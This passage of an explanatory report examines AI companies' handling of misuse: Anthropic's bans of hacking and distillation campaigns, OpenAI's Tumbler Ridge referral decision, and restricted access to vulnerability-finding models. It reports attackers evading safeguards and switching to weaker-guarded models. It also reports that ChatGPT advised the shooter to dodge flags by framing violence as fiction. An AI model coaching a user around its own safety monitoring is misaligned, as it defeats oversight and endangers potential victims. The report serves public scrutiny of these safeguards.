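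However, the bans came after the group had broken in. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long it ran undetected. The company also found signs that the group had given other teams lasting access to some networks. Only the victims could remove that access, so warning them may have prevented more harm than banning the accounts did.

Later cases give a better idea of the delays. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. The attacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. Anthropic says the campaign ran for a month and breached at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks. Reviewing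 an account's whole history helps less when most of it comes from an innocent customer.

Intrusions can also end long before a human investigator steps in. One of the criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Only an automatic block could have stopped this in time. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has since introduced such blocks on its most capable models, with a verification programme for people doing legitimate security work.

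Providers have more time to catch propaganda, because its makers have to build an audience before it does much harm. A provider that takes weeks to notice may still be early enough. The network of 70 news sites had published at least 8,913 articles by the time Anthropic removed the account, but most of the articles Anthropic identified had drawn little visible response.

A banned user may come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban. Anthropic has had the same problem with distillation, in which a rival trains a model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* mentions a single reseller network with more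 than 20,000 accounts.

Users can also switch models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some attackers use different models at different stages of their work. According to Anthropic, staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable 5 but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards therefore worked on that model, but Zhipu could still use others. The safeguards prevented harm only to the extent that the other models served Zhipu less well, and nobody has measured that difference.

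### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the November report. Some called it "made up" or said that Anthropic had overstated the incident, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and described standard techniques that defenders could already detect. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without these indicators, defenders couldn't check whether the same group had attacked them.

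Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements. Sharing them may have protected those organisations, but it did not help smaller companies without such agreements, and independent researchers still had no evidence to examine.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but noted that nobody outside the company knew which tasks the AI had really sped up and which the hackers could have done as well with standard tools. The value of the ban depends on how much the AI helped. Klein's estimate of a ten-person team suggests that the group lost a lot, but the estimate comes from Anthropic, whose product and monitoring are both in question.

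Anthropic also had to correct its own summary, which first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, the company changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error was large, and request speed is the evidence Anthropic relies on most to show that Claude was working largely alone. Even the corrected speed is too fast for a person typing commands, but ordinary automated tools can easily exceed it.

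The case for blaming China is similarly hard to check. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he couldn't reveal all the evidence.

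Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they had private ones. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. But Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told Congress that the group had invested significant resources in getting around the company's safeguards and detection, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. That makes Saade's explanation less likely. Perhaps Claude was better than the alternatives and the hackers thought it worth the risk.

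Anthropic's 2026 report is easier to check. It lists internet addresses used in some of the operations, and outside evidence supports its account of one operation. In that case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence had tampered with hotel wifi to infect guests' devices, and Microsoft had published its own report on that method in July 2026. Similarly, the evidence in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) about Korean-speaking users who wanted help with malware overlapped with findings by the security company Trellix. Such overlap gives outsiders some reason to believe the rest of a report, though it doesn't confirm every detail.

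### What the number of bans measures

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period. The figures below come from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its Transparency Hub. The last column is calculated from the rounded numbers.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
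| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | about 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | about 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | about 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | about 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, which could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to ban. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason, so a reader can't tell how many of the 11.4 million accounts were involved in hacking or weapons. In 2025 the company described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy, but the 2026 editions also mention its terms of service and its rules about which countries it serves. Some of the increase may therefore come from people banned only for using Claude in a country Anthropic doesn't serve.

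Anthropic also reversed 42,000 mistaken bans in the first half of 2026, about 25 times as many as in the previous six months, and appeals succeeded about three times as often. The true number of mistaken bans is probably higher, since some people open a new account or go to a competitor instead of appealing.

The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of how many people were behind them. Anthropic traced a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to one company, the Chinese AI developer Moonshot. If Anthropic banned them all, they all count towards the total. The hacktivist with the stolen keys, who broke into at least 14 organisations, might have added very little to it, because the keys belonged to other people's accounts.

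The number of banned accounts also doesn't measure how much harm they would have done. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that the company banned. They had produced posts about data centres and American tariffs. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no response, so the bans probably prevented little harm. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were in either cluster. In October 2025 it said that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but this figure can't be compared with Anthropic's count of accounts because one network may contain thousands of them.

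Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the hackers in the first half of their study as medium risk or higher, and 56% in the second half, but they accept that better detection may account for some of the rise. They also selected the 832 accounts for having enough detail to analyse, so the percentages may not hold for other banned hackers.

To estimate the harm that bans prevent, an outsider would need to know how long each attacker was active before the ban, what the attacker achieved in that time, and what the attacker achieved afterwards with a new account or another model. Of this information, Anthropic has published only a partial account of what GTG-1002 achieved before the ban: a handful of intrusions among roughly 30 targets.

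## Deciding when to tell the police: the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of 17-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar because of what she had written about gun violence. It did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, a British Columbia town of about 2,400 people, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself.

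Banning a hacker from Claude takes away one of his tools. A ban does much less to stop someone who may be planning a shooting, because it doesn't affect their access to guns. The company therefore also has to decide whether to warn the police or others who could intervene.

### From a flag to a decision

The Wall Street Journal revealed on 20 February 2026 that OpenAI had known about the account. An automated system had flagged scenes of gun violence that the attacker described, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*.

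OpenAI confirmed that it had considered contacting the RCMP, Canada's national police force. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company's standard for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning. The company contacted the RCMP only after the shooting.

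Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that human reviewers had considered both whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). She also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

The table sets the case against the procedure that OpenAI described two months later in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

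| Step | Who acts | What happened in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Software | It flagged the account |
| Human review | Trained staff | They found a breach of the rules |
| Ban | OpenAI | It closed the account |
| Closer investigation and referral | Staff, now with advice from mental health and behavioural experts | Employees debated a referral, and OpenAI decided against it |
| Police assessment | Police | The police had no report to assess |

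More flagging would not have changed the decision in June. A more sensitive classifier might have alerted reviewers a little sooner, but they would have applied the same standard and had more harmless conversations to read.

OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but it missed the shooter's second account. Better detection might have helped there. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on the chat history, describes repeated conversations about firearms between June 2025 and February 2026, and others about explosives, suicide and mass shootings. ChatGPT sometimes refused a request and then answered when she tried again. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions.

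While she was using the second account, OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the account it had banned in June. A flag on the second account after the change might therefore have led to a referral. A review of the accounts banned under the old criteria might also have led to one, but O'Leary did not say whether the company had done such a review.

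### What remains in dispute

British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, gives a different account of the June decision. It alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leaders refused because the case did not meet a "higher threshold", according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The province names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among those who overruled the staff. This allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), and it remains unproven.

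Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, called the banned account's conversations "explicit, flagged threats" in a 2026 statement, whereas OpenAI says it saw no credible planning. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the conversations named a real shopping mall as a target. If so, OpenAI had more specific evidence than general talk of violence.

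Nobody can be sure what the police would have done with a report from OpenAI. The province says in its lawsuit that "one telephone call" to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. But the police had already visited the attacker's home several times over her mental health, and they had once seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. They might have treated a report as another sign of problems they already knew about.

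Telling the police might also have mattered a great deal. A relative told The Globe and Mail that the guns went back to the house about a month before the shooting, long after the ban. A record of violent conversations could have given police a reason to keep them. It is uncertain whether keeping them would have made a difference, because the RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main weapon used at the school, while a court filing that surfaced in November claims that police returned a gun later used in the attack.

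### Where to set the threshold

OpenAI's standard for telling the police requires a risk to be credible and imminent. The shooting happened about eight months after the ban. US prosecutors say the attacker and an alleged accomplice, who has pleaded not guilty, exchanged messages about preparing it from November 2025 onward. OpenAI may therefore have been right in June that no attack was imminent. A company that reports only imminent risks will fail to report some people who go on to kill, even if its reviewers make no mistakes.

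A company still has reasons to report only imminent threats to the police. Police have more to act on when someone threatens to attack a school tomorrow than when someone has been imagining an attack for months. Someone with a vague plan is also more likely to drop it, or never to have meant it.

OpenAI kept the words "imminent and credible" but now lets reviewers refer a user to the police even if the user has not mentioned a target, a means or a time. That makes sense, since someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot the date. It also leaves more to the reviewer's judgment, so two reviewers may disagree about the same conversation.

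Few people who write about shootings ever carry one out, so a lower threshold would mostly add reports about people who are venting, writing fiction or unwell. Fiction is especially hard to handle. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT advised the attacker to avoid another flag by presenting violence as fiction or as hypothetical, and that she did so. If reviewers ignore anything that looks like a story, people like her can easily evade them, but reporting violent stories will send the police to novelists and teenagers writing stories for school.

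Reviewers can judge the danger better by reading the rest of the account, as investigators do with hackers who split up their work. A violent story is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger if the user has also asked about real guns, talked of suicide and been banned before for the same subject. OpenAI could have found all of this if it had connected the two accounts. However, this kind of review requires the company to keep and read more of what its users write.

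Lawyers for the victims' families allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*. They present this as a bad motive, but if it is true, it also shows how hard the choice was. Thousands of other users must have looked about as dangerous as the attacker, and very few of them can have gone on to shoot anyone.

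OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or just over two a day, for a service with hundreds of millions of users. At that rate, it is far from reporting everyone who writes about violence, but without a baseline the figure doesn't show whether the new threshold is in the right place.

### Privacy and the fear of being reported

When police want a user's data, they normally have to give OpenAI a subpoena, court order or search warrant. OpenAI (2025) requires them to identify the account and specify which records they want. A voluntary referral requires none of these steps. An employee reads a private conversation, judges that its author is dangerous and passes it to the police, who may have had no grounds to ask for it.

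Privacy was not a legal obstacle to telling the police in June 2025. OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside Europe and the United States allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, but left the decision to the company, as Tom's Hardware notes. OpenAI has said that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. For example, officers who arrive unannounced at the home of someone in a mental health crisis may make the crisis worse.

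Reporting users to the police also affects people who are never reported. Someone troubled by violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to ChatGPT for fear of a police visit. They then won't see the crisis lines that ChatGPT offers, and OpenAI loses its chance to notice a real danger. Others may switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company reviews the conversations. People with lawful reasons to write about violence may avoid the subject altogether.

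It is hard to tell how often any of this happens, because people who keep quiet leave no record. One user who did adapt was the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who kept using ChatGPT after her ban but took care not to trigger another flag. She was reacting to the loss of an account, and the prospect of a police visit would presumably make people even more careful.

OpenAI says it reports only a small number of cases, after trained people have read the flagged conversation in context. It limits reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality. Human review should prevent many mistaken reports, since software can't easily tell a threat from a joke. But it also means that strangers read private conversations, and in June 2025 the people who had read them disagreed about whether to tell the police. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban but doesn't describe any way to appeal against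 a report to the police.

Regular figures on referrals over violence would help outsiders judge whether the criteria really are narrow, but OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has none. The page does show how often governments ask OpenAI for data. OpenAI received 309 requests in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026. Ten of the 309 were emergency requests, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of those ten. The page also shows that OpenAI sent 126,597 reports about child exploitation in six months to the American clearing house for such reports.

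Alerting someone other than the police might be better for some people at risk of hurting others. In autumn 2025 OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, and the company may alert parents if reviewers see signs of acute distress. In April 2026 it announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact. These alerts reveal less than a police report, but they work only if set up beforehand, and OpenAI designed them mainly for users who might harm themselves. The attacker had turned 18 before the parental controls existed. A relative may also be the person in danger, as the attacker's mother was.

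### What Canada asked for and what OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February 2026 and afterwards called it "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. O'Leary's letter followed two days later. At the ministers' request, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police so that its reports would reach them quickly. It also promised to get better at finding banned users who return, to periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems, and to work with the Canadian government on its referral criteria.

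The promise about returning users most directly addresses what went wrong after June. The police contacts are useful but would have made no difference here, because OpenAI never tried to make a report. All of these commitments were voluntary. OpenAI still writes its own criteria, and outsiders cannot verify its claim that it would now refer the account to the police.

In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

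Sharma also asked the federal government to amend Canada's Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable for criminal conduct arising from their technology, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. A duty to report dangerous users would be a separate requirement, and it would need to define who counts as dangerous. Either law could encourage too many reports if companies faced punishment for staying silent but not for reporting harmless people.

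Sharma's party then lost the provincial election. In November she called on the incoming Conservative premier, Lorne Doerkson, to confirm that he would continue the lawsuit and the push for a new law, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first civil suit in March 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*). Victims' families filed seven suits in the United States in April, and survivors added 30 in September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia and the local school district sued later that month. They want OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and a replacement school, and the court to order changes to ChatGPT.

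The plaintiffs' two main complaints are that OpenAI failed to warn the police and that it sold a defective product. According to Michigan Public (2026), the families say OpenAI designed GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to go along with violent thoughts and elaborate on them when it should have challenged them. If they are right about the product, OpenAI needs to change how the model responds, and a better policy on when to tell the police would not fix that fault. The conversations on the second account matter more to the product complaint than those OpenAI reviewed in June.

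The Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee considers failure to warn a real legal theory but a difficult one. California's Supreme Court held in 1976, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would in effect extend a similar duty to a company with hundreds of millions of users it has never met. Their best answer, as Lee describes the province's case, is that OpenAI's own people had recognised the danger, so the company didn't have to predict it.

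Under that argument, a company is liable because its staff read a conversation and saw a threat, so other companies may decide that it is safer to read fewer conversations. A court could avoid this by also holding companies responsible for dangers they would have seen with reasonable checks, but it would then have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable.

OpenAI wants the cases moved to Canada. It argues that the police officers, health workers and school officials who know most about the causes of the attack live there, where a California court cannot subpoena them, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Their evidence would bear on whether a call to the police in June 2025 could have prevented the shooting.

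The company also tried to keep the chat logs secret, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and an American law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected those arguments. She noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown the American law applied to ChatGPT, as CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. She allowed only narrow redactions, including advice on making weapons. Global News gives 8 December as the date for unsealing the logs. Their release should let outsiders compare what the reviewers saw in June 2025 with the standard they applied.

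## Limiting cyber capabilities to chosen users: Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Trusted Access

Besides banning users or reporting them to the police after they misuse a model, a company can decide beforehand who may use a dangerous capability. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both did this with models that are very good at finding vulnerabilities, software flaws that let an attacker break in, steal data or crash a system.

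Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, but to fix them. A request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code", OpenAI's example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), could come from either. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore base access on who is asking. Anthropic began by giving access only to about 50 organisations it had chosen. OpenAI invited people and companies to apply, and checked who they were.

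### Why the companies held the models back

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on simulated multi-step cyberattacks. One of these simulations, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its general-purpose models, completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for the earlier GPT-5.5. Anthropic says that its Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations.

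In a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeds at 95% of steps will complete all 32 about 19% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% will do so about 72% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be only slightly better than GPT-5.5 at each step. Ten attempts per model are too few to measure the gap precisely. A real company may also have staff who notice intruders and shut them out.

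Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview also found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in real software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the fault.

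Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is useful because the same organisation examined nearly the same product with both models, though it may have searched harder the second time.

### Anthropic's chosen organisations

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

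Anthropic wanted flaws fixed before attackers had a model that could find them. It chose organisations whose software many others rely on, because one repair to a browser, for example, protects everyone who installs the new version. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that an attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

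The White House objected to widening access. Anthropic says it expanded access in June after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government, so it may not have chosen the members entirely on its own.

An update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives early results. The partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, including 400 found by the web infrastructure company Cloudflare. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. The model rated 6,202 flaws in them as serious. Human reviewers, most of them at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

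Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14%. The count is low partly because many reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic still had another 827 confirmed flaws to report.

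The number of flaws found is also a poor guide to the number of attacks prevented. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator who now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, says in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6% of vulnerabilities. If that rate held for the partners' 10,000 flaws, attackers would have used 500 or 600 of them. Nobody can say in advance which ones, so the partners still have good reason to repair them all.

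Anthropic has since moved towards letting people apply for access. In October it announced three access tiers for security professionals, which include its newer model Mythos 5.1, and said Glasswing members would move into one of them.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It kept the usual refusal training and classifiers but put fewer obstacles in front of people who proved their identity. Shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests, for users who passed its highest level of checks.

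Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to the programme. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity". OpenAI first gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

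OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* divides approved users into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, who review code, analyse malicious software and check patches. Daybreak Red is for specialists who test the security of systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. The table shows what each tier provides for three models, according to OpenAI's help pages.

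| Access | Who can get it | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any customer with the model | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards, with one exception | None |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Only with separate approval |

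GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests from the public and from most Blue users. The exception is Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval. The later GPT-6.2 Astra removes this exception, so the user needs Red. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals for Blue users on Astra, and meanwhile directs them to GPT-6 Sol.

The gap between the tiers was already large with earlier models. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* describes an internal test in which OpenAI requested help with advanced tasks, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Red customers can use, completed 95% of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2% through Blue, so Blue approval made almost no difference for this kind of work. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with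 the routine defensive tasks OpenAI intends it for.

An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires stronger account security, which makes a stolen password much less useful. This includes a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present when signing in. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. If the user turns these protections off, OpenAI can withdraw its approval, and the user has to verify again.

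OpenAI reviews organisations separately and may ask about their security work and intended tasks. Organisations may use Daybreak only on systems that they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass the access on to their customers. To use GPT-6 Cyber, they must also connect from approved internet addresses.

Approval doesn't include OpenAI's zero-retention option. An organisation that already has this option must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber. A bank has reason not to want details of its unrepaired security flaws stored at another company. But without records, OpenAI would find it hard to notice if an approved user started attacking someone else.

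OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that the model found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox. It also reports that a search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, cost $1.2 million. News accounts differ on whether that search produced working attacks on 948 flaws or patches for 948 possible ones. Either way, that is about $1,270 each. Many criminal groups could afford that, so the main barrier to their running such a search is OpenAI's refusal to sell them access.

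### What a head start has to achieve

Both companies say restricting access gives defenders time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release their models without safeguards. OpenAI calls the period before attackers get equal tools the "Defender's Window". Its length depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up.

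The head start prevents an attack only if defenders find the flaw, write a patch and get it onto the affected machines before attackers can exploit the flaw. AI models have made finding flaws much faster, and many Glasswing partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches. But the people who run each machine still have to install the patch, and they may want to test it first in case it breaks something.

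Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. Daniel says it used to take a month or two before anyone published a working demonstration of an attack, and another month or two before criminals had it in their tools. He says this now takes hours or days. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations warned that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

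### The PHP vulnerability

PHP is a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, including those built with WordPress. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password.

The bug occurs when PHP runs out of memory while handling a request, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). PHP then stops what it is doing and jumps to its clean-up code. Any piece of data it was still building stays in memory half-finished, and the clean-up code treats it as complete. An attacker who sends the right content can control what is in that piece and so make the server run the attacker's commands.

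PHP's developers had known about the underlying fault since 2024, but had not seen how anyone could exploit it and had repeatedly put off a full repair. On 30 July 2026 Calif, a Californian security firm, began examining PHP under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* programme, which helps open-source projects find and fix flaws. According to *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the PHP Foundation requested the examination and Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol for it. The security company Wiz later found the flaws independently with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

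| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif starts work on PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports the first flaw to PHP's developers |
| 19 August | Wiz finds the first flaw independently |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell |
| 20 October | News of the flaws spreads online |
| 21 October | The PHP project publishes the fix, a day earlier than planned |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency confirms that attackers are using the flaws |

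Daniel Card, a security consultant, says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) that a person, not the model, decided where to look. Ryan Austin, the Calif researcher who found the flaws, says he used no special models and no tools that others couldn't get, according to OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026).

If Austin is right, access to a secret model doesn't explain Calif's lead. GPT-5.6 Sol was a general-purpose model, and a criminal could also have used it to look for flaws in PHP. Its standard safeguards would probably have refused many of his requests, but he could have presented the early work as ordinary debugging. Wiz found the first flaw eight days after Calif had reported it, which suggests that others would soon have found it too. That also weakens the complaint that Calif made a harmless flaw dangerous by working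 out how to exploit it.

The fix came ten weeks after Calif's first report because it required major changes to PHP's engine. The people involved had to keep the flaws secret during that time, and they almost succeeded. The attempted attack that Amazon reported, on 17 October, hit a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract hackers. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaw. The PHP Foundation's director said that nobody had reported exploitation before the fix came out, which is compatible with a failed attempt on a decoy.

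Websites got the PHP fix much faster when their hosting company installed updates than when each owner had to. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites that were not yet showing a fixed version on 22 October. On five networks where the hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 95.6% of the sites showed the fix two days after its release. On four other providers' cloud servers, where owners install updates themselves, only 12.5% did, rising to 22.7% after two weeks.

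Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports a wider count by the security company Censys. After nearly a week, 11.2 million of the PHP services that reveal their version had a fixed one and 32.5 million did not. Patching had slowed sharply by then. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because some Linux distributions install a fix without changing the version number. They also exclude about 58 million services that hide their version.

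Many owners could not simply install an update. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that about 24 million services ran PHP 8.1 or older, for which the project offered source code fixes but no finished release. Only about 8.8 million of the vulnerable services, or roughly a quarter, could move straight to an official fixed version. A head start of a year instead of ten weeks would do little to protect servers whose owners stopped updating them years ago.

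The damage so far has been much smaller than the number of exposed servers would suggest. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Cloudflare's chief executive counted tens of thousands of attack attempts in the first 45 minutes after disclosure and later spoke of millions. The British government took 32 of its online services down, largely as a precaution. But two weeks after the fix there was no sign of a mass break-in. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) reports that the security firm Dream had confirmed intrusions into 25 firewalls and management servers. Three of those appeared to belong to US government bodies.

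Defenders deserve some of the credit for this. Cloudflare switched on firewall rules against the attack about nine hours before the public announcement, including for customers on its free plan. The managed hosts updated their customers' sites without waiting for the owners. In both cases, one well-prepared company protected many people who did nothing themselves. Anthropic hopes Project Glasswing will work the same way.

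The flaws were also hard to exploit. An attack depends on how the owner has configured the server, and most servers place code at random positions in memory, so an attacker has to guess where it is. Many of the published attack programs didn't work on real systems. It is therefore hard to say how much damage early discovery prevented. A more easily exploited flaw in equally old software could have done much more damage, even with the same ten weeks of preparation.

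### Who gets protected, and who decides

The PHP Foundation maintains software behind most of the web with one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). An organization that small gains little from a powerful model if it has no one to read the results. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes an effort to address this, in which security engineers check each finding before it reaches the maintainers and then help with the repair. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security groups, and in August its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help maintainers.

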